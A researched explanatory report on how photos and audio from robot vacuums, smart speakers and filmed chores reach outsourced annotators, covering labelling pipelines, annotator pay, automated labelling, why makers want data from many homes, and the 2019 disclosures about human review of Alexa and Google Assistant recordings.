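# How Recordings from Home Devices Reach Outsourced Data Annotators

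## How a recording made at home becomes labelled training data

Robot vacuums, voice assistants, doorbell cameras, smart glasses and household robots carry cameras or microphones, and the software that interprets what they pick up relies mostly on machine learning, which means it learns from examples. A vacuum steers around a sock because its maker trained a model on many pictures of floors in which people or software had marked the socks. This marking is called data annotation, a term that covers any label, box, transcript or rating that people or software attach to a recording so that a model can learn from it or engineers can test the model. The people who do this work, called annotators, seldom have a contract with the device's maker. Most work through an annotation vendor, a company that supplies annotators, and many live in lower-income countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines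 and Venezuela.

Test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took photographs inside homes in North America, Europe and Asia that reached workers in Venezuela, according to Marketplace's radio interview *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023).

### Where the recordings come from

Some recordings come from test users, who are volunteers, employees and paid participants running a development version of a device at home. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reported that iRobot found some of its testers through Betabound, a website where people apply to try out products. iRobot told Marketplace that it had added hardware and software to the testers' robots specifically to collect data, so a tester supplied far more data than someone who bought a robot in a shop.

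Customers' own devices should send less data. iRobot said in the same statement that its retail j Series vacuum immediately deletes any image in which it detects a person. Recordings can still leave a customer's home when something goes wrong. The Australian consumer group CHOICE warns in *What your robot vacuum knows about you* that if a vacuum has trouble with image recognition, people outside the manufacturer may see pictures of the home.

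Companies also pay people to film their own work. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reported on men and women who record their chores for robot developers. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection from Hub Labs, a San Francisco data company, with 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 contributors who wore a phone on the head while they worked. Household footage makes up 17% of the hours. Another 27% is classed as workplace footage but shows trades practised in homes, so about 44% of the video was recorded in homes.

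Labelling differs from teleoperation, the live control of a robot by a person elsewhere, though both let a stranger see inside the home. An annotator labels a finished recording, while a teleoperator moves the robot's arms and watches through its cameras. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the system logs the robot's state alongside the camera images during teleoperation, and the model learns from this data to predict the operator's next movement. The operator's commands supply the correct answers, which makes much of the labelling unnecessary. But each session occupies a robot and a person, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the data proves useful.

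### One picture, stage by stage

Suppose a test robot vacuum photographs a living room containing a sofa, a rug, a charging cable, a sock and somebody's bare feet at the edge of the frame.

When the robot captures a picture, the image exists only in its memory, and nobody sees it. On a retail device, the image may never leave the robot. For example, the onboard software may detect a cable, turn the robot and discard the image.

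The development robot uploads the frame to the maker's servers, where any employee with the right permissions can open it.

A robot vacuum takes thousands of near-identical pictures of the same rug, and labelling them all would waste money, so engineers look for pictures that will improve the model. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Meta model that finds and outlines objects, describes searching a large pool for images on which the current version of the model failed. A vacuum maker that uses this method will skip the empty rug and pick the picture of a cable half under a sock next to a foot.

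**Automatic filtering.** Software can remove sensitive material before anyone views a recording. At Hub Labs, models check one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text, then remove what they flag. Anything a filter misses goes on to the next stage with the rest of the recording.

**Transfer.** The maker sends the vendor a copy of the recordings or gives it access to the maker's own storage. Either way, the vendor usually acts as a "processor", the term in European law for a party that handles personal data on behalf of the one that decides their use. iRobot acknowledged sharing more than 2 million images with several contractors, according to AdGuard's *This sucks*, a summary of the magazine's investigation.

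**Labelling.** The picture appears in an annotator's browser with a set of instructions. The task may concern only the cable, but the annotator sees the feet as well. The annotator's location depends on the vendor. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) profiles Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who labels data for the vendor Appen from an apartment in Colombia. She shares it with five relatives, and her mother uses the living room as a hair salon. Nothing suggests that pictures of private homes reached her laptop, but this is an ordinary setting for the work, and a client has little control over who else sees the screen.

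**Quality check.** A second worker usually reviews the labels. Supervisors at the vendor and engineers at the device maker may then look at a sample of the labelled pictures, so four or five people can see the same one.

During training, a program gives the model each picture in the collection, compares the model's prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. No person needs to look at the pictures at this stage.

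The maker has a reason to keep pictures after training, since the next model can learn from the same labels and engineers need a fixed set of pictures to compare versions. The maker can delete its own copies and require the vendor to delete theirs, but neither can delete a screenshot that it does not know about. Publication is harder still to reverse. Hub Labs released its video under a licence that lets anyone copy and share it.

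### What annotators do with a recording

The work varies with the device and with what the model has to learn. These are typical examples:

| Task | What the annotator receives | What the annotator returns |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing boxes | A photograph of a living-room floor | A rectangle round the sock, with the label "sock" |
| Outlining objects | The same photograph | A line that follows the exact edge of the cable |
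| Transcribing speech | A four-second clip from a smart speaker | "Turn off the kitchen light", with a note that a child is talking in the background |
| Describing video step by step | Two minutes of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task | "Open dishwasher", "take out plate", each with a start and end time |
| Rating an answer | A user's request and an assistant's reply | A score for following the request and another for tone |

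Labelling time depends heavily on the type of label. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) gives about seven seconds for drawing a single box and up to an hour and a half for outlining everything in an image. Video can also require many labels. EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a research collection reviewed in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), holds 100 hours of video from 37 people in 45 kitchens. It is divided into 89,977 short actions, on average one every four seconds, each labelled with a verb and a noun.

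Much of the difficulty is deciding what a label should cover. Carion and colleagues give the example of a mirror, where it is unclear whether the label should include the frame. Guidelines settle some of these questions in advance. For their test data, the Meta researchers also collected labels from three experts and allowed more than one valid interpretation.

Rating conversations can expose as much about users as a photograph does. A writer under the pseudonym Katya judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She told her story in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

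### Who does the work, and for how much

Most data workers are between 20 and 35, and a large share hold degrees, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study that the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency. Many of these graduates found no matching job at home.

Annotators reach the work by two main routes. Crowdwork platforms, such as Scale AI's Remotasks, post tasks online for independent contractors, who work on their own computers. Outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Kenya and Uganda, employ workers in offices, mostly on short contracts and under close supervision. Some technology companies also have their own systems for distributing tasks. Microsoft staff, for example, post small tasks on an internal system for workers recruited by outside vendors.

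In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the research group SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of them linked to Amazon. The count is based on public information and probably misses some. A vendor may also subcontract the work. Participants in GIZ's African consultations said that several layers of subcontracting left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages, and that nobody told them what the data were for. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". An annotator may be unable to find out which company's device took a picture, and the household cannot find out who looked at it.

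Some annotators are paid by the task. Fuentes, for example, saw a queue that listed each task's title, an anonymous client number, the number of units and a price, usually a few cents per unit. When a well-paid task appeared, she had seconds to claim it. She could withdraw her earnings only once they reached $10. In some weeks she made $6 to $8, and on rare occasions she made $300 in a few hours. Annotators paid this way earn nothing while they wait for tasks, and Silva notes that crowdwork platforms pay only for work the client accepts. Annotators at outsourcing firms have to meet targets instead. GIZ reports that they are required to be 98% to 99% accurate and are threatened with extra hours or dismissal if they fall short.

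GIZ cites pay equivalent to $1.50 to $2 an hour for the lowest-paid workers in the trade. More recently, WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 data workers in Kenya. In the previous month, the men had earned about $200 on average from their main platform or employer, and the women about $170. Most earned more than the legal minimum wage once the researchers adjusted for hours, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living costs and the expenses of the job. The averages are rough because the sample is small and the respondents answered during mass layoffs.

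Advertised rates for AI training work can be high, but simple tasks such as drawing boxes around socks are probably at the low end. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board that gathers listings from many platforms, showed 4,968 open roles with a median rate of $50 an hour. Only 18% of the roles were open to applicants worldwide, and many require a doctor, a lawyer or a programmer. Mercor, one of the companies that recruit such experts, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Pay also varies by platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that, for the same kind of work, the highest-paying platform typically advertises 3.8 times the rate of the lowest.

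Cost is the obvious reason makers outsource annotation. Griffin and colleagues quote $0.036 per box from one of the least expensive annotation services. As a rough estimate, if each of iRobot's 2 million images had needed ten boxes, drawing them would have cost $720,000 and taken about 39,000 hours, or a year for some twenty people. A maker could hire that many people, but it would have to find them other work once the model was finished, whereas a vendor can expand and shrink its workforce on demand.

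By the same figures, little of the price may reach the annotator. At seven seconds a box, a worker draws about 514 boxes an hour, for which the service charges about $18.50. The wages of $1.50 to $2 are far below that, though the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different companies and the $18.50 also has to cover review, software and profit.

Vendors keep prices down by recruiting where people need the money. Scale AI started in the Philippines and Kenya, which had low wages, good English and experience of outsourcing. Then Venezuela's economy collapsed. By mid-2018, about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two rival platforms, where they made up three quarters of the workforce, MIT Technology Review reported. Clients can also leave quickly. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs, WageIndicator reported.

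### What models now label by themselves

Software can now draw boxes around common objects far more cheaply than people can. Griffin and colleagues estimated the cost of relabelling four public image collections containing 3.4 million boxes in total. People would need 6,703 hours, and an annotation service would charge about $124,000. An existing detection model needed 1.27 hours on a rented processor, at a cost of $1.18.

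The quality of the automatic labels depended on how many kinds of object the model had to recognise. The researchers scored these labels against human ones on a scale where 1 means the model found every object and invented none. The best scores were 0.785 on a collection with 20 everyday categories and 0.215 on one with 1,203, including "eye dropper" and "car battery". Homes are full of such things, which belong to what researchers call a long tail of objects, layouts and events that are each rare but together common. Later models do better. SAM 3, from November 2025, raised the best score on the 1,203-category collection from 38.5 to 48.8 out of 100, by a stricter measure that judges outlines instead of boxes.

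Meta's account of building SAM 3 describes how people and models now divide the work of labelling. One model proposes names for things in a picture, and another outlines each of them. A checker then accepts or rejects each outline, and there is a further check for missing objects. At first, people did all the checking and covered 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Meta then trained models on their verdicts, and these models took over most of the checking. The next phase added 122 million pairs. Throughput roughly doubled compared with human checking alone, and annotators spent their time repairing outlines that had failed the checks.

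Indoor scenes with several people are still hard to label automatically. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compared SAM 3 with human labels on 620 frames. The model found 88% to 98% of the people, depending on the scene, but in the most crowded scene it drew 3,596 outlines where the annotators had marked 2,128 people. A person still has to look at the picture to delete the extra outlines, though this is quicker than drawing outlines by hand.

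Describing video step by step has moved towards automation within about a year. In *World In Your Hands* (2025), a collection of hand movements for training robots, people still checked where each action began and ended, assigned it a skill and an object, and corrected instructions that did not match. By October 2026, software for *UniWAM* (2026), a robot model, could cut long egocentric videos into events and write several candidate descriptions of each, from which a language model picked one. Amirian and colleagues run six of their nine stages automatically on all footage and also leave the descriptions to a model, but a human reviewer's decision overrides the software's. Different groups built these systems for different purposes, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of change over time.

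Automation reduces human labour more for some labelling questions than for others. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports on a system that sorts online videos by type of problem and divides the work between people and models. The system cut human labour by 27% for one type of problem, 52% for another and 85% for a third. People are left mostly with cases where a model has low confidence or makes a confident error. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) gives an example of a confident error, involving a truck behind a fence that the software labelled with confidence and that human annotators often did not recognise as a truck. People also produce the reference labels that engineers use to test the models, and they rate answers where no automatic test of quality exists.

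Automation lowers the chance that a person sees any given recording, but it does not necessarily lower the number of recordings that people see. If a system removes 85% of the human work per video and the maker collects seven times as many videos, annotators watch slightly more than before. Hub Labs plans growth on that scale, from 10,124 hours to 100,000.

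## Why makers want data from many real homes

Makers record in other people's homes mainly to capture the long tail of rare objects, layouts and events. A maker could avoid much of the trouble of recording strangers by running the robot every day in a furnished flat next to its office, but it would miss much of that tail. Statistical methods can estimate how much of the tail is still missing from a collection and how fast the missing part shrinks as the maker collects more data.

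### How much a robot has not seen yet

Suppose that annotators have labelled n objects in pictures of homes, and that some kinds of object, such as a pasta machine, turn up only once in the whole collection. The chance that the next object belongs to a kind nobody has labelled is then about:

unseen share ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ n

This is the Good–Turing estimate as it appears in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014). *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

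If one object is removed from the collection at random, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once. The removed object can stand in for a newly collected one, so the proportion of objects whose kind occurred only once estimates the chance that the next object collected will be of a new kind.

With 1,000,000 labelled objects and 5,000 kinds seen only once, the unseen share is 0.5%. A robot that encounters 200 objects per run will meet an average of one new kind each time. The chance of meeting at least one on a given run is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Many of these will do no harm, since a vacuum can drive round an unfamiliar vase without identifying it, but objects that wrongly look safe to drive over cause problems.

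More data reduces the unseen share, but slowly. Suppose the k-th most common kind makes up a share p = C × k^(−a) of all objects, where C is a constant and a is above 1 so that the shares can add up to 1. After n objects, the chance that a kind with share p is still missing is (1 − p)^n, so the expected unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds.

This sum, the unseen share, is roughly the combined share of all kinds rarer than 1 in n, because a much more common kind has almost certainly turned up already and adds nearly nothing, while a much rarer kind is probably still missing and adds its whole share. The share at rank k, C × k^(−a), falls to 1/n at k = (Cn)^(1/a). The shares beyond rank k add up to roughly C × k^(1−a) ÷ (a − 1), and substituting the cut-off rank gives a constant times n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

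The cost of progress depends heavily on a:

| Value of a | Unseen share falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−0.67) | 2.8 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−0.5) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.6 | n^(−0.375) | 6.3 times | 460 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−0.17) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

If the objects in the example follow this law exactly, 5,000 kinds seen only once in a million objects means that a is about 1.6. The maker would then need about 460 million labelled objects to get from one new kind per run to one every ten runs. At the low-end price of $0.036 per box, the boxes alone would cost roughly $17 million.

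The true value of *a* for household objects could be quite different, so these figures only show the scale of the problem. The estimate of the unseen share is more reliable. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that for tails of this type, the estimate's relative error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2a)), which is about 1% in the example. But no estimator works for every possible distribution, and all of this assumes that the objects are a random sample.

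### Why homes count for more than pictures

Pictures from one robot vacuum are far from a random sample of household objects. If the robot photographs the same living room 10,000 times, it records the same lamp and rug thousands of times. Hardly any kind of object appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next object will be a new kind drops to nearly zero. That estimate is about right for the robot's next run in the same room, but much too low for the flat next door.

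Counting homes instead of objects fixes this. By the same reasoning as before, a maker can estimate how many new kinds the next home will add by dividing the number of kinds found in exactly one home by the number of homes. If a maker has covered 1,000 homes and 5,000 kinds each appeared in only one home, the next home will add about five new kinds. Once the robot has recorded what is in the first 1,000 homes, taking more pictures there does little to change this estimate.

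Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem. With H homes and m pictures from each, the collection carries about as much information as this number of independent pictures:

effective number = H × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike two pictures from the same home are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 homes, 1,000 pictures from each, and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 100,000 pictures carry about as much information as 990 independent ones. Doubling the number of pictures per home raises that figure to about 995, while doubling the homes raises it to about 1,980.

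### What happened when researchers varied the number of homes

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested this directly. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a model that controls a two-armed wheeled robot. They had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. They trained separate versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version got the same number of distinct examples, so versions with fewer locations had more examples from each. They tested the versions on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data: putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed.

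Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms. In another test, the robot had to pick up whichever object a person named. Success also rose with the number of locations, and it rose faster for categories of object that were in the training data than for new ones. The researchers attribute the improvement to the new household items in each additional home.

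The researchers also trained versions of the model on home recordings alone, leaving out data from other kinds of robot, laboratories and the web. These versions did much worse, even when the recordings came from the test rooms. In the full model, 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework. Still, about a hundred homes were enough to match the control on these four chores. That is a lot for a research team to visit, but very few compared with the number of customers a large vacuum maker has. Unusual cases, such as unfamiliar drawer handles, continued to cause failures.

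These recordings also needed annotation. For every recording of a chore with several steps, people wrote descriptions of the steps, such as "pick up pillow".

An earlier experiment looked in more detail at the separate effects of adding places and adding recordings. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) had people use a hand-held gripper to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, trained models on various subsets and tested the models in eight new environments. Models trained in more environments scored higher, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping.

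About 50 demonstrations per environment were enough when each environment had its own object. With 32 such environments, the robots succeeded in new places with new objects 85% to 92.5% of the time, depending on the task. Putting up to four different objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but the benefit was negligible with 16.

The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of environments. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, each with its own object, compared with 32 for a score of 0.93. By a rough calculation, the shortfall falls about as the inverse square root of the number of environments, the same rate as in the table for a = 2. The match may well be a coincidence. Each fit rests on six data points, robots fail for many reasons besides unfamiliar objects, and the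 environments were everyday places that need not have been homes. Each model also learned only one task.

Results from 2026 mostly agree. *EgoVerse* (2026), a study of first-person video for robot learning, kept the amount of footage fixed at a few hours and varied the number of scenes and demonstrators. Adding scenes was the most reliable way to improve predictions of movement in unseen scenes. But the study measured prediction error, which Lin and colleagues found often fails to track how well a real robot performs.

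*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared variety in scenes with variety in objects. Training on one object in more scenes raised success in unseen scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points, but did not help with unseen objects. Training on eight objects did help with unseen objects when using the better of two training methods. This is a point in favour of real homes, because a new home usually supplies both a new scene and new objects.

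### Video of people as a substitute for robot recordings

Putting a robot and an operator in thousands of homes would be very expensive, so several groups have tried training robots on video of people using their own hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects. Software estimated the position of each wearer's wrists and fingers, and the model learned to predict their next movements. The researchers then adapted versions of the model trained on different amounts of video to a robot with two human-like hands and gave it five tasks, such as rolling up a T-shirt and unscrewing a bottle cap. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, on a scale where 1 is a finished task.

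The error in predicting human hand movements fell along an almost perfect curve:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours. A squared error can't be negative, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, and every doubling of the video lowers it by 0.002. The error closely tracked the robot's performance, so there is direct evidence that it matters, unlike in *EgoVerse*.

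The model still needed robot data. To compare video quantities, Zheng and colleagues adapted each version with 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task, or 20 for the T-shirt. Their full method adds a stage that uses about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. After this stage, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones were enough for the robot to fold a shirt with a success rate of 0.88. Versions that lacked either the large video collection or the matching stage failed at this.

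*EgoScale* is weaker evidence for private homes than it first looks. Home environments supplied only 9.5% of the video hours, less than half the share of retail and consumer goods. The number of places also grew with the number of hours, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) has the same limitation. Its tests on four tasks showed gains at every step from 0 to 7,831 hours of first-person video, with the robot data held fixed.

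Companies that collect video use this research to decide what to collect. Amirian and colleagues cite the experiments by Physical Intelligence and by Lin's team as reasons to measure how many environments and objects a collection covers. They acknowledge that several of the studies they rely on varied robot or gripper demonstrations rather than video of people.

### Staged apartments and public video

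Training data gathered in a flat next to the office prepares a robot poorly for other homes. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) further trained the π0.5 model on 200 demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen. The robot completed 67.8% of the steps in its tasks in that kitchen, 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The comparison is a little uneven because the robot attempted five tasks in the kitchen, three in the pantry and two in the home. Even inside the mock kitchen, performance fell sharply when the researchers moved the furniture or changed the lighting, and going from 50 demonstrations to 200 helped only a little.

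Mock homes seem to work much better for testing than for training. Physical Intelligence ran its model in three real homes and in its mock rooms, and found similar performance in both. So a maker can compare versions of its software in a mock home without recording anybody, as long as the training data came from elsewhere.

Public video is a stronger alternative to private recordings. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 hours of first-person video with 5,000 hours of robot recordings for the first phase of training. The video came from HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of human activity gathered from the web. After the same further training on 1,500 robot demonstrations, the model that started with video had success rates 52.5% higher in conditions like those in its training and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the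 video. Robot recordings tend to come from a limited number of workstations and scripted tasks, and adding more of them did little to improve performance on unseen tasks.

Training on public video weakens the case for filming inside private homes for a robot with arms, at least in the first phase of training. Public video is less useful for a robot vacuum, because its camera sits a few centimetres above the floor and people rarely upload footage from that height, such as the view under a sofa. Uploaded videos are also a biased sample of what goes on at home, because people choose what to share. Even large collections made for robotics can contain almost no footage of homes. Egocentric-100K, for example, has 100,405 hours of video from 14,228 workers, but it shows factory work.

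### Simulation and generated video

Nobody has to label simulated recordings, which matters for privacy, because the simulator already holds the name and position of every object. Baik and Lee produced about 200,000 simulated robot recordings in 100 computer-generated houses, with about a million questions and answers about what the robot could see. Although their robot trained on no real recordings of robots, it performed about equally well in the mock kitchen, the pantry and the real home, where the model trained on mock-kitchen demonstrations had failed.

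*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports an even stronger result for picking things up and putting them down. A model trained on simulated robot data succeeded in 79.2% of trials across four real settings, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 adapted to the same type of robot arm and trained on a large amount of real data. The simulation-trained robot opened doors in only two of nine attempts, partly because of faulty hardware.

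Variety appears to matter in simulators too. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) held demonstrations at 1,000 and raised the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000. Success in unseen scenes rose steadily, whereas adding demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds brought diminishing gains. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens and also found that results improved with more kitchens, at least when the test kitchens were also simulated.

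*MolmoB0T* is the main evidence against the value of more homes. When the number of demonstrations was held at 50,000, training in more simulated environments had little effect. The researchers suggest that picking up an object depends more on its shape than on the room around it, and that their model had already learned from ordinary photographs to handle varied backgrounds. They add that each environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest set was fairly varied. The real-world part of the comparison used only 30 trials per version, in one room, and could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more homes always help. They probably help most where the task depends on the layout of the home or on unfamiliar objects.

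Simulators are weakest with soft objects. Both *SimVLA* and *MolmoB0T* leave deformable objects, such as towels, to future work, and *MolmoB0T* says that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work. The weakness with soft objects matters less for a robot vacuum, which has to recognise a sock but not fold it. A bigger problem for the vacuum is that a simulated home contains only what its designer put there. Baik and Lee's kitchens have 80 types of mug and 40 types of bowl, but a designer who has never thought of a pasta machine on the floor will not include one. The robots in both papers also relied on models previously trained on real photographs, so their training was not entirely simulated.

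Generated video could fill some of these gaps. In *DreamGen* (2025), researchers adapted a video-generating model to their robot and used its output as training data. The team had teleoperated the robot for only one task in one place, but it learned 22 new behaviours and could perform them in familiar and unfamiliar places. *RoboDream* (2026) gives users more control over the scene. They supply a picture of a background and pictures of objects, and the model generates a video of the robot handling those objects there.

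With this method, a maker might need only one photograph of a kitchen with nobody in it, rather than hours of filming in each home. But somebody still has to supply the kitchen and the objects, so makers cannot use the method to learn what homes contain. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that existing methods struggle to produce varied scenes that remain physically plausible. Some of the systems described here are newer than the survey and may do better.

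### Rare events and ordinary days

Most of this evidence supports recording in many homes, not recording in customers' homes for months. Physical Intelligence collected 400 hours of data with its wheeled robots, an average of about four hours per home. A company can collect that much by sending paid operators for an afternoon, with the household's agreement, and asking the residents to stay out of the room.

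Short visits work well for recording furniture and objects but will miss most rare events. Suppose a robot vacuum comes across a spilled drink on one run in 500. On average, 400 single-run visits would yield less than one example, while a thousand robots running daily in occupied homes would yield two a day. Once the maker knows spills are a problem, it can stage them in its own flat, but it cannot stage accidents that nobody at the company has thought of. To find those, it needs robots running in homes where people are living as usual, and those robots will also photograph the people.

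## Contractors who listened to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri recordings

Smart speakers record everyday life in people's homes, data that a robot maker cannot stage. Consumers bought 78 million of them in 2018. In 2019, people who worked on Amazon's, Google's and Apple's voice assistants told journalists that their job was to listen to recordings of customers. They also described recordings made by mistake, when nobody was talking to the device.

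### How a wake word starts a recording

The microphone in a smart speaker is always on, but the speaker should send sound to its maker only after somebody says the wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". A small program on the device keeps the last second or two of sound in memory and overwrites it as new sound comes in. A neural network repeatedly scores how closely this sound resembles the wake word. If the score passes a threshold, a light comes on and the speaker sends the request to the maker's servers, where larger models interpret it.

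The program can miss a real wake word, or it can produce a false activation, a recording that starts when nobody meant to address the device. Some ordinary speech sounds like a wake word. *When Speakers Are All Ears*, a Mon(IoT)r Lab project at Northeastern University that tests smart speakers in controlled experiments, gives the example of "I'm sorry", which resembles "Hey Siri" in some accents. The French "avec sa" can pass for "Alexa", and the Spanish "hecho" for "Echo". The sound of a zip could also set off Siri.

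Engineers can make one kind of mistake rarer by moving the threshold, but the other kind then becomes more common. Suppose a speaker checks for the wake word once a second and hears ten hours of talk and television a day, which makes 36,000 checks. The household addresses it ten times. Suppose also that the scores for background sound and for the real wake word each follow a bell curve, with the two centres about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Three possible thresholds then give these results:

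| Threshold | Real requests missed | False activations per day | False activations as a share of all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 24 | 71% |
| Medium | 5% | 1.8 | 16% |
| High | 13% | 0.18 | 2% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why even a good detector produces many unwanted recordings. At the medium threshold, it errs on only one background check in 20,000, but nearly one recording in six still comes from a false activation because the speaker runs 3,600 background checks for every real request. A maker also has a commercial reason to avoid the high threshold, since customers notice when a speaker ignores them but may miss a false activation if nobody is looking at the light.

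Recordings from false activations are more likely than requests to contain private talk, because they capture whatever people were saying to each other when they didn't know the device was listening. They are stored with the requests because the software can't reliably tell the two apart, which is also why it started recording.

Engineers also have a reason to send false activations to reviewers. To improve the detector, they need examples of sounds that wrongly triggered it, much as Meta's researchers looked for images on which their model had failed. Someone has to listen to a clip to confirm that the activation was a mistake.

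### Alexa reviewers and their daily quota of clips

Bloomberg published the first disclosure in April 2019, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted it as *Humans listen to Alexa's chats* (2019). Seven people who had worked on Alexa's review programme described it to the reporters. Amazon used thousands of reviewers, both contractors and its own staff, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest said reviewers went through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or one about every 32 seconds if they took no breaks.

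Most of the work was dull. A man in Boston searched the recordings for "Taylor Swift" and labeled them to show that the customer meant the singer. But one reviewer said that each reviewer also transcribed up to 100 clips a day in which Alexa had detected no wake word or had started by accident. The rules required reviewers to transcribe these clips too.

Reviewers heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help. Two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania who asked for guidance were told it was not Amazon's job to interfere. Reviewers also shared clips in internal chat rooms, sometimes for help with a mumbled word and sometimes because a clip was funny, which let people other than the assigned reviewer hear them.

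Amazon replied that it annotated "an extremely small sample" of recordings and that the reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a customer. That sample is still many clips. A thousand reviewers working at half the top speed would hear 500,000 a day.

The claim about identity was weaker than it sounded, because a screenshot seen by Bloomberg showed the customer's first name, account number and device serial number next to the recording. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that some team members could also see customers' geographic coordinates and type them into mapping software to find a home address (Price, 2019, *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*).

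Amazon told customers that it used their requests to train its speech recognition, but did not say that people listened to the recordings. Florian Schaub, who studies smart-speaker privacy at the University of Michigan, told Bloomberg that the public had come to assume that machine learning did all the work. Customers could opt out of having their recordings used to develop new features, but Amazon said that reviewers might still analyse their recordings.

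### The leak of Google Assistant recordings

In July 2019, the Belgian public broadcaster VRT obtained recordings, so its reporters could check what the workers told them. A man employed by one of Google's subcontractors had contacted VRT after the Alexa story and showed its reporters the system he used. They listened to more than 1,000 clips. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* reported that in 153 of them nobody had clearly said the wake words. These 153 included bedroom conversations, family rows, parents talking to their children and business calls.

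The 153 clips make up at most 15% of the total, close to the middle row of the table above, but this share is weak evidence about Google Assistant in general. The clips were in Dutch, came from a single leak, and may not have been typical even of what Dutch-language reviewers heard. VRT also learned that Google sent reviewers commands that its software had trouble analysing. If Google mainly chose clips this way, false activations were probably more common in the review queue than among recordings as a whole.

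Thousands of people worldwide did this work, about a dozen of them on Dutch recordings. Reviewers corrected a transcript produced by software, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and transcribed even coughs. Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but people who said their own names or addresses could still be identified, and reviewers often searched for names on Google or Facebook to check the spelling. VRT tracked down several of the people recorded and played them their clips, and a couple in the Flemish town of Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild.

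Another of VRT's sources had transcribed a clip of a woman in evident distress. Reviewers had to mark account numbers and passwords as sensitive, but they had no clear instructions for a case like hers.

Google replied in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*. It accused the reviewer of breaking its data security rules by leaking the clips and promised an investigation. It said that reviewers listened to about 0.2% of audio clips and were told to transcribe only speech directed at Google, leaving out background conversations. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the coughs, and reviewers can still hear conversations they are told not to transcribe.

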